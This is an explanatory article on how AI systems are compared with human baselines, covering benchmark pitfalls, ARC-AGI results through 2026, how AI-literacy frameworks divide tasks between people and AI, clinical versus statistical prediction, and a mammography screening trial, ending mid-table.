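# Which tasks AI systems outperform humans on and which remain human strengths

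## What it means for an AI system to outperform people

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by perceiving, reasoning or judging. Comparisons between these systems and people usually concern a *task*, a bounded piece of work with an input, an output and some standard of success, such as finding a fracture on an X-ray or translating a contract. An AI system outperforms people on a task when its outputs meet the standard better than theirs do. Researchers call the people in the comparison, and the conditions they worked under, the *human baseline*. A claim that an AI system is better than humans is hard to interpret unless it specifies both the task and the baseline.

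The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* distinguishes two ways an AI system can surpass people. A quantitatively superhuman system does what people can do, but faster, more accurately or over more data, while a qualitatively superhuman system does something people cannot do at all. Nearly all published comparisons are quantitative, because researchers can only measure human performance on tasks that people can attempt.

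AI systems come in three main kinds. A predictor can do only the task it was trained for, which is to take data of a fixed form and estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A *language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text, and often images, and responds to instructions, so a single model can draft a letter, solve an equation and describe a photograph. An *agent* is usually a language model inside software that lets it take many steps with tools, such as a web browser, to reach a goal. The surrounding software can greatly affect performance. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle tests, the same model at the same effort setting scored 62.7% with a minimal version of this software and 98.6% with a version that preserved its earlier reasoning.

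### The choices that fix a result

In an invented example, a test asks participants to sort 100 photographs of wild mushrooms into edible and poisonous. An AI system gets 80 right. Fifty adults picked at random, with ten seconds per photograph, average 61, and ten professional mycologists average 93. A newspaper could truthfully report either that AI beats people at recognising poisonous mushrooms or that it still trails them. If the fifty adults instead had a field guide and five minutes per photograph, their average might rise to 84, above the system's unchanged score of 80.

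Suppose also that the system's 20 errors include every photograph of the death cap, a deadly mushroom, and that it costs one cent per photograph, while a mycologist charges four dollars. A museum labelling a million archive pictures would sensibly choose the system, but a forager deciding what to eat would not.

There is no neutral choice of which people to compare an AI system with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. It recommends reporting the share of that sample the system outperforms, which is more informative than reporting only a win or loss. Such a sample contains few specialists in any one field, though, so a system could outperform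 99% of it on a mycology test and still do worse than a good mycologist. The OECD acknowledges that its own rating scales sometimes compare AI with average human performance and sometimes with expert performance.

Whether an AI system outperforms people can depend as much on the test conditions as on which people are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared human participants with 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. In one condition, people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Human accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Thirteen models beat people in the first condition but only six did in the second, although the models and questions were the same. Many of the 20 models are small or old, so the count of six is weak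 evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

In the same experiment, Kang and colleagues obtained a human score no higher than 60.6% on V\*, a test of small details in large pictures, whereas the published human score is 98.95%. The questions had two options, so guessing would give 50%. Participants viewed the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the distinction between performance and competence. A low score may result from how testers administered a task rather than from a missing ability, whether the test-taker is a person or a machine.

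The result of a comparison also depends on the tools and time allowed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, the cases were extreme, and the testers barred the physicians from using search engines or consulting colleagues, which no hospital does. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the best agents of an earlier generation scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Which result is more relevant depends on how much time is available for the work.

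The result also depends on which items the test includes. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same trials, which rules out the crudest mismatches but doesn't settle which trials to include. A test built from rare diseases will favour a system with wide recall, while one built from puzzles that current AI systems fail will favour people.

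An average also hides how errors are distributed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes performance with "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, where a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. This matters more in work that demands high reliability. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and its best-known figures assume success half the time. According to an analysis that Margondai and colleagues cite, the tasks are about a quarter as long when systems must succeed 80% of the time.

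Accounting for cost can also reverse a ranking, and costs change quickly. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. Paying people would have been far cheaper, since ordinary people solve these puzzles in a few minutes. On the harder successor test, according to the LessWrong forum post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, the later GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, while human testers earned $5 for each task they solved, plus an attendance fee.

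### Benchmarks and how they mislead

Most published comparisons rest on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A job is much less clearly defined. The OECD notes that occupations are collections of tasks, which any one technology will affect quite differently, and that most tasks draw on several abilities at once. A pharmacist, for example, recalls drug interactions, which a benchmark can test with a few hundred questions, but also notices that a customer seems confused about the dose, phones a doctor whose handwriting is ambiguous, and answers for any mistake. An AI system with a perfect score on the questions has shown only that it can recall drug interactions. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework consists of benchmarks, say that benchmarks do not replace testing a system in the setting where it will work. Some newer tests do use real professional assignments.

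A benchmark can mismeasure even the narrow skill it is meant to test. The best-known cause is contamination, or leakage, in which the test items or close copies of them end up in a system's training material and the score then reflects memory. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence of this for SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software. Given only the description of a fault, models could name the file that contained it far more often for software projects in the benchmark than for other projects. Keeping items secret helps, which is why ARC Prize recognises only scores on a hidden test set, but the protection weakens as the items are reused. The organisers of ARC-AGI-1 used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that this disclosed about 10,000 scores, each of which gave a small hint about the hidden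 items.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score near the top, because it can no longer separate them from each other or from very able people. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table of scores, lists ten entries from June to November 2026 with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Errors in the answer key also limit how high a system can score by answering correctly. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, have faulty answers, so a system could approach 100% only by reproducing the mistakes.

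Human baselines are often the weakest part of comparisons between AI systems and people. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests of image understanding. Fifty-two had no human score, more than a quarter gave a score without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit. Reporting standards have begun to address this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how their conditions differed from the AI system's.

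Even a well-reported figure can be misread, such as the human score of 100% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle solved. The 100% score means that at least two people solved each puzzle at least in part, not that anyone solved them all.

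The LessWrong post estimates that the average tester solved 53% or less of the puzzles on which ARC Prize scores AI systems. Testers succeeded in 62% of their attempts across all the puzzles tried out, including many that the designers later dropped. The post also notes that testers had a fixed session and a reward for each solution, which gave them reason to skip hard puzzles, so even 53% may understate what people can do when they persist. An AI system scoring 60% on this benchmark is either well short of what people can solve collectively or slightly ahead of the typical person, depending on which human figure it is compared with.

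### The jagged frontier

An AI system may be strong on one task and weak on another that looks similar and no harder, a pattern usually called the *jagged frontier*. The common assumption that a system able to do a hard task can do an easier one therefore often fails. The phrase comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's D3, describes the experiment.

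In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One assignment was to develop and market a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. Those who scored in the lower half on an initial assessment improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half.

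The other assignment was a brand strategy case. The spreadsheet data alone suggested the wrong conclusion, and reaching the right one required noticing remarks buried in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its answer. Both assignments resembled the consultants' usual work, and they had no indication that GPT-4 was reliable for only one of them.

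The experiment compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it did not measure GPT-4 against consultants. It also tested a 2023 model, and the frontier has shifted a great deal since. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that difficult mathematics was "famously outside the frontier until recently". Some gaps have closed, but AI performance remains uneven. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), contrasted models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad with their inability to tell the time reliably.

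### How comparisons age

AI progress makes old comparisons with humans unreliable, sometimes before they are published. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues published a chart of human and AI scores that lists ARC-AGI-2 under "Humans retain the advantage", with AI at 4.9%. The chart's title calls such advantages durable. They explain in the text that scores under 5% date from the benchmark's release in 2025, and that the best commercial systems were still far below the human baseline at the end of that year. By July 2026, AI's standing relative to humans on the benchmark was very different.

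| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% | Chollet and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | ARC Prize |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |

Leakage could explain some of the rise. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk of this because the semi-private puzzles used for these scores have passed through companies' commercial services. But leakage would have to account for more than 80 percentage points for the chart to be right, and by November systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all scored above 93%. Before the chart came out, AI systems had overtaken the typical person on this test by every human figure except 100%, which no individual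 is known to have achieved.

It is easy to rely on outdated AI scores, because the paper that introduces a benchmark is the natural one to cite and usually reports the lowest scores AI systems will ever get on it. Designers choose items that current systems fail. "Easy for humans, hard for AI" was an explicit guideline for ARC-AGI-2. Human scores stay roughly the same after that, while new AI systems come out every few weeks. The date of the system tested therefore matters more than the publication date, which can be much later. The OECD's capability ratings, for instance, describe AI as of November 2024.

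Forecasts about a benchmark can also be wrong. The LessWrong writer had not thought a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 possible. When a Google system reached it, the writer predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%, but GPT-6.2 did in November.

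## How competence frameworks divide tasks between people and AI

A benchmark score describes how one AI system performed on one set of tasks at one date. Schools and adult education need brief guidance that stays accurate for longer, usually a sentence or two on what AI does well and what people should keep doing themselves. This guidance appears in *competence frameworks*, which are published lists of what learners, citizens or workers should know and be able to do.

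Sentences in competence frameworks that divide tasks between people and AI tend to mix three kinds of claim: how well AI systems do a task; whether they understand, feel or reason; and which choices people should keep, however well AI performs. Test results bear directly only on how well AI does a task.

### Fitts's list

Engineers were dividing tasks between people and machines long before schools taught AI. In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which included eleven short statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. According to these statements, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising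 judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once.

A designer could use the list to assign each function of a new system to whichever side did it better. Nehemiah Jordan objected in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963) that people and machines are complementary, and that comparing them is a mistake. To compare them, engineers have to describe a person's work in terms that suit a machine, such as speed or error rate. Once they have described the work that way, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so people tend to lose the comparison eventually, and the designer still does not know what work to give them.

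Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a different criticism in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that a designer cannot hand a task to a machine without changing the work people do. Someone has to set the machine up, watch it, work out what it is doing and step in when it fails. Even an accurate list of strengths does not show how much of this new work a given division of tasks will create, or whether people will do it well.

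Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014, arguing that it had survived because it was simple, general and roughly right. But two abilities it assigned to people in 1951, perceiving patterns and storing large amounts of information, are now standard examples of what computers do well. Fitts's group had allowed for such changes by comparing people with "present-day machines".

### Frameworks for AI literacy

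Duri Long and Brian Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) proposed seventeen competences for people without technical training. One, on AI's strengths and weaknesses, is the ability to identify which kinds of problem AI handles well and which are harder for it, and to use this to decide when to rely on human skills. This competence does not depend on any particular division of tasks, so it can remain useful as the technology changes.

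An example in DigComp 2.2, the European Commission's 2022 digital competence framework for citizens, states that people should be aware that AI systems easily do things humans cannot, such as identifying patterns in huge amounts of data, while humans easily do things AI systems cannot, such as understanding, deciding what to do and applying human values. The example presents these claims as parallel, although they differ in kind. Researchers can test how well a system finds patterns, but "understanding" refers at least partly to a system's inner nature. "Deciding what to do" could mean either that AI systems decide badly or that the decision is not theirs to make.

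Judith Cosgrove and Romina Cachia's DigComp 3.0 replaced that version in November 2025 and brought AI into the framework's competences more systematically. Cachia also belonged to the expert group for the OECD and European Commission's framework for schools, which includes some definitions from DigComp 3.0, such as those of bias and copyright.

The 2024 *AI competency framework for students* from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, contains twelve competences in four groups: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. The human-centred group begins with human agency and human accountability, the ideas that people should direct AI and answer for its use. These are mainly claims about who ought to decide, so they would still make sense even if AI systems outperformed people at everything on Fitts's list.

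### The AILit Framework, draft and final

The OECD and the European Commission wrote the AI Literacy Framework (AILit Framework) for primary and secondary schools. They published a review draft, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), in May 2025 and consulted more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries. The final version, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), appeared on 18 June 2026. Schools are not obliged to follow it, but it informs a test of media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds.

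Both versions include "knowledge statements", short sentences on what learners need to know. The wording on what AI can do, what it lacks and who should decide changed between versions.

| Subject | Draft, May 2025 | Final version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | "Excels at" pattern recognition and automation | "Can perform" pattern recognition, automation and content creation |
| What AI lacks | Emotions, ethical reasoning, context and originality | The same four, plus critical thinking, "despite simulating those in its outputs" |
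| Understanding | Generative AI lacks "authentic understanding and intent" | Generative AI lacks "authentic human understanding and intent" |
| Who decides | People must be responsible for decisions that reflect human judgement and ethical considerations | People must exercise agency and keep the capacity to decide for themselves across all uses of AI |

None of these statements in either version ranks AI above people at a task. Kivinen (2025), a member of the expert group, did make that comparison in *AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education*, October 2025 slides presenting the draft to educators. Kivinen wrote that AI systems can process vast datasets and recognise statistical correlations "quicker and better than humans". The claim doesn't specify which people, or whether "better" means finding more correlations or telling the meaningful ones from coincidences.

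The final wording is safer but less informative, because even a system that recognises patterns badly "can perform" pattern recognition, while "excels at" implies a high standard. Reviewers had complained that the draft presented AI's role in learners' everyday lives too positively, according to the summary of feedback in the German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026). This may explain the milder verb.

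Adding the word "human" also weakened the statement about understanding. Read literally, it now means only that generative AI does not understand as people do, which leaves open whether it understands in some other way. In the final version's introduction, the OECD and European Union go further, describing AI systems as producing results without consciousness, understanding or intent. They also describe curiosity, empathy, ethical competence, creativity and critical thinking as distinctly human abilities. In the launch announcement, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, Rowe (2026) added that AI systems "cannot replace human judgment, care, or relationships".

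The AILit Framework cites four works, from 2016, 2021, 2022 and 2023, to support statement 3.1, which describes what AI can do and what it lacks. Their age may matter little for an argument that computers have no emotions, but it matters much more if a teacher uses the statement as a guide to what current systems do badly, since every system in the ARC-AGI-2 comparison above is newer than all four works.

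The glossary has a clearer comparison with people. In it, the OECD and European Union define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and state that no such system exists. This gives a human baseline, but a reader would still need to know which tasks count towards versatility and how well a system must do on each.

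### Dividing up work in the classroom

The final framework groups 19 competences into four domains, called Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Manage AI is the domain about dividing work between people and AI. Its stated aim is to keep human effort for "judgement, creativity, relationship building and domain expertise". It has four competences:

- **Deciding whether to use AI for a task.** Beginners match tools to schoolwork with a teacher's guidance. Advanced learners go through the steps of writing an essay and identify which ones AI could assist with and which need their own voice and reasoning.
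- **Choosing a suitable kind of AI.** Learners compare systems that follow fixed rules with systems that learn from data. In one activity, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by set criteria, and the class watches what happens when a picture fits none of them.
- **Breaking a problem into parts.** Learners decide which steps to automate, which to do with AI's help and which to do themselves.
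- **Monitoring the work.** Learners set checkpoints, compare the results with their goals and change the division of work if necessary.

For the first of these competences, the AILit Framework suggests an exercise in which a teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". Pupils defend their choice to classmates who chose differently, and they switch corners if the others convince them. There is no answer key, and pupils can admit that they don't know.

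In another activity, pupils classify problems such as predicting the weather, comforting a friend and detecting plagiarism as data-based, emotional, creative and so on, then discuss whether AI could help. Sorting by category is easy to teach, but it works only if AI performs about equally well on all tasks in a category, which the jagged frontier makes unlikely. For example, the two assignments in the GPT-4 consulting experiment could both be classified as "business analysis", but the model helped with only one of them.

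Some apparent limits of AI are limits on the information it has. To illustrate AI literacy, the OECD and European Commission invented Jun, a 13-year-old who organises a volunteering event. He uses AI to draft schedules but assigns the volunteers himself, based on his classmates' personalities and strengths. Jun may well do this better, since he knows his classmates and the system has only what he typed. If he described each of them in a paragraph, the system could do as well as he does, or better. Statement 3.1 lists "context" among the things AI lacks, without distinguishing between systems that cannot use context and systems that have not been given any.

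The competence on breaking problems into parts includes the activity that comes closest to a real comparison. Teams of pupils first decide which steps will rely on AI and which on people. They then make two versions of the same product under time pressure, one with AI and one without, compare the results, and revise the division. This small experiment has a human baseline, and its evidence comes from the system the pupils actually use. The comparison is rough, though, because the same pupils make both versions and may learn from the first.

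That evidence could also conflict with what the same pupils have learned about AI. In one AILit Framework activity, a class writes stories inspired by "unexpected results" from AI-generated images. According to Statement 3.1, however, AI has no originality. A pupil might reasonably ask how something without originality produced an idea that nobody in the class had thought of. The statement's answer is that AI simulates originality, but this describes AI's inner nature and doesn't settle how useful or surprising the idea was.

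### What evidence can settle

Suppose the teacher calls out "comforting a friend" and three pupils walk to the "Human Only" corner for different kinds of reasons. One thinks a chatbot would write a clumsy message. Another thinks a chatbot doesn't care about the friend. The third thinks friends owe each other comfort and should not hand the job over.

A researcher could test the claim about clumsy messages by asking people to rate messages without telling them who or what wrote each one. If the chatbot's messages scored higher, the pupil who made the claim would have to leave the corner or find another reason. The other two pupils could accept the result and stay where they were, because neither had mentioned the quality of the message.

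Several items in statement 3.1 can be read as more than one kind of claim. "Lacks emotions" is about inner nature. "Lacks critical thinking" could mean that AI systems often fail to spot bad arguments, which a test can measure, or that they aren't really thinking even when they do spot them. The phrase "despite simulating those in its outputs" favours the second reading. It also makes the statement hard to refute with tests, since any impressive output can count as simulation.

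The protection makes statement 3.1 less useful for its purpose in the classroom. The AILit Framework lists the statement as background for deciding whether to use AI on a task. For many tasks, only the quality of the output matters. A weather model does not understand rain in the framework's sense, but that is no reason to ignore its forecast. For other tasks, the process matters too. An apology written by a chatbot may be eloquent and still fail, because the recipient wanted the sender to think about what happened.

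The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, instead rate AI performance on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from level 1 to level 5, where AI would match the full range of the human ability. As of November 2024, the OECD placed AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for the rest.

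The OECD rated AI at level 2 for metacognition and critical thinking and level 3 for creativity, then a year later co-published a framework stating that AI lacks critical thinking and originality. The two documents are compatible if the scales describe what AI systems produce and the framework describes what goes on inside them, but a teacher reading both would have to work that out alone. The scales are the better guide to what AI could do at the time, although a single level for "creativity" averages over tasks as different as naming a product and writing a novel.

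The claims about inner nature are disputed. *Shared Minds* (2026), a review of cognitive science and AI research, rejects a sharp divide between human understanding and machine pattern matching, and proposes that human and artificial cognition both rely on statistical processing, associations between patterns, and approximation. If this is right, saying that a system only matches patterns doesn't by itself show that it lacks understanding, since the same description would cover much of human thought. But the argument doesn't show that AI systems do understand, because two systems can share these features and differ in others that matter.

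On the other side, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people reason from theories about causes, whereas AI makes predictions from past data and is therefore largely imitative. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. Some people believed it was possible before the available data supported it, and that belief led them to run experiments that produced new data. The argument combines a claim about how AI works, that it reasons differently from people, with a claim about performance, that only people can generate real novelty. Evidence about what AI systems produce can count against the second claim, but the first could be true even if AI systems made many discoveries.

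How much test results reveal about an AI system's inner nature depends on how behaviour relates to understanding, a question better benchmarks would not settle. People who think understanding is simply the ability to answer, explain and apply will take high scores as strong evidence of it, but people who think it requires consciousness will not.

Claims about who should decide need a different kind of support from claims about accuracy. Suppose a school has a system that identifies 90% of the pupils who will drop out, while teachers identify 70%, and the system raises no more false alarms than they do. The school would have a good reason to look at the system's predictions. It would still have to decide whether to call the parents, whether to tell pupils their scores, and who answers to a family when a prediction is wrong. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems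 even when they are accurate.

Performance can still matter indirectly. If a teacher keeps a decision only because AI would decide worse, evidence that AI decides better removes that reason. Such evidence would not affect a decision kept because pupils are entitled to an explanation from someone accountable. The final framework states that people must exercise agency across all uses of AI but does not specify which reason applies, so it gives little help in judging when the conclusion should change.

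Schools also keep some tasks human because pupils learn by doing them. Calculators have been better than children at long division for decades, yet children still practise it. The OECD and European Union note that learners who use AI may hand in better work or seem to master ideas faster without lasting gains in learning. A pupil could therefore put "writing a history essay" under "Human Only" even if they believe AI writes better ones.

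### Durable statements and their cost

The AILit Framework lists "durable" as one of its six development principles. The OECD and European Commission explain this as identifying knowledge and skills that will stay relevant as AI evolves. The framework uses concepts that "transcend specific tools or trends". Reviewers broadly approved, and agreed that the competences would remain valid as the technology developed.

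Teachers can actually teach a short, general sentence, whereas a list of what each current model can do would be out of date before most of them had read it. The framework took thirteen months to go from draft to final version, and the related PISA test is three years later. The OECD and European Union also point out that new tools often appear faster than research on their effects. Only about one teacher in three was using AI in 2024, according to the OECD's survey of teachers.

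The three kinds of claim go out of date at different rates. A claim about who ought to decide can last as long as the values behind it, and one about inner nature can last as long as the philosophical dispute. A claim about performance depends on the systems available, so in AI it can be out of date within months. Between the draft and the final version, AI systems went from failing nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 to solving most of it. One benchmark does not refute statement 3.1, but it shows how much AI performance can change during a single round of consultation.

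Wording can hide this problem without solving it. "AI can perform tasks like pattern recognition" will stay true because it leaves out how well AI performs them. "AI lacks critical thinking" will also stay true if it refers to AI's inner nature. But a 12-year-old who hears it in 2026 will more likely take it as a prediction that AI will be bad at finding the flaw in an argument. By the time that pupil takes the PISA test at 15, the prediction may be badly wrong. Pupils who discover this may start to doubt what else they learned about AI, including the advice to check its outputs, even though that advice doesn't depend on the prediction.

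The framework can largely be defended on the grounds that statement 3.1 is one sentence among many and that the activities teach pupils to compare, question and revise. When pupils make the same product with and without AI, they see how the results compare at the time, whatever the year or system. This is close to what Long and Magerko asked for in 2020, an ability to find out what AI does well.

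Statement 3.1's remaining weakness is that it has no date. Fitts's group wrote "present-day machines", so a reader in 2026 knows that their list describes the machines of 1951. Statement 3.1 refers only to "AI", although AI systems change from year to year and a spam filter and a language model have different limits. If the statement included a date and the type of system, the OECD and the European Commission would have to revise it regularly, and a teacher in 2029 could see at once that it was three years old.

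## Finding patterns in data and predicting outcomes

Competence frameworks cite pattern recognition as the standard example of what AI does well, and the evidence for this predates most AI. By the 1950s, psychologists had found in some studies that a few lines of arithmetic could match or beat trained professionals at prediction. Prediction here includes estimating present facts, such as whether a woman has breast cancer, as well as future events.

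### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, a professional reviews test scores, interview notes and records and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum, turns the same information into an estimate. Even in statistical prediction, a person may have held the interview or rated the reference letters.

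In almost every study the psychologist Paul Meehl found, a formula predicted outcomes at least as well as professionals did. According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), Meehl knew of only one exception by 1965, and another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, soon disputed it.

Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. An earlier summary of this evidence, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), reports that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal and eight favoured the professionals. When the two are equally accurate, the formula still has an advantage because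 it takes almost no time to run.

Dawes gives an example from his own department at the University of Oregon, where teaching staff rated graduate students' progress some years after the admissions committee had rated them as applicants. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A weighted sum of a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.38. The committee's figure is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable ratings, but other studies gave similar results.

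| What was predicted | Judges, on average | Formula copying each judge | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

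Universities and clinics resisted these findings. One dean, told that the formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with outcomes and the committee's about 0.2, replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in outcomes and one of 0.2 for only 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the remaining 84% was predictable. The dean still had a point, because a formula that predicts better than every expert can be wrong about many individuals.

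### Why a formula can beat the judge it copies

The second column of figures in the table is the strangest. Researchers worked out how much weight each judge gave to each piece of information, or cue, and then used those weights in a formula to predict in the judge's place. These formulas predicted better than the judges did, even though they were based only on the judges' own habits.

The reason is consistency. Suppose an admissions tutor has a policy, the weights she applies on average, that would give ratings with a correlation of 0.5 with students' later grades. She doesn't apply it identically every time, because she is harsher when tired or after reading an outstanding file. Her ratings have a reliability of 0.64, which means 64% of the variation in them comes from her policy and 36% from noise. If she forgot the files and rated them again, the two sets of ratings would have a correlation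 of 0.64.

The correlation between her ratings and her own policy is the square root of that figure, 0.8. Since the noise is unrelated to the students' grades, her ratings correlate with the grades at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A formula that applies her policy without the noise correlates with them at 0.5. The formula therefore explains 25% of the variation in grades, while the tutor's own ratings explain 16%.

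She could close most of the gap by rating every file on four separate days and averaging the ratings. The average would have a reliability of about 0.88, which would give a correlation of roughly 0.47. But this would take four times the work, and the formula would still predict slightly better.

The calculation assumes that her departures from policy are pure noise. If some of them reflect something true about an applicant that the formula leaves out, that information is lost. In most of the studies, this loss was smaller than the gain from consistency. The formula was more accurate than the judge it copied for all 80 student judges at Illinois, and for 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists in the study of psychosis and neurosis.

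Formulas that imitated bank loan officers' judgments predicted bankruptcies better than the officers did, once Goldberg reanalysed the data to correct for some very skewed financial ratios. The officers had looked like an exception in the original analysis, where 43 of them predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years and averaged 74% correct, against 72% for the formulas. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were 80% correct, and only nine of the officers did better.

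However, consistency explains less than it seems to. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also built thousands of formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue, so that higher test scores always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, these formulas did about as well as those copied from judges, and formulas with equal weights did better still. The experts' sense of how much each cue mattered had therefore added very little. Success depended on knowing which cues to use, the direction of each and how to add them up.

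Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and recording cues but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relationship with how long patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

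Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the table's four rows, because fitting weights well takes a lot of data. Dawes estimated that a formula needs 15 or 20 past cases for each cue before fitted weights do better than equal ones. Modern AI systems, by contrast, learn from hundreds of thousands of cases or more. Those that read images also learn which features to look for, a task Dawes had regarded as the experts' special contribution.

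### Reading mammograms

Breast screening is a prediction problem with many cases and subtle signs. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, tested whether AI could change how mammograms are assigned to radiologists. Developers trained, validated and tested the AI system on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. A radiologist reading 5,000 examinations a year would need 40 years to read that many.

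Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of a woman's last one. These are the cancers that screening missed or that grew afterwards. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the final results:

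| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

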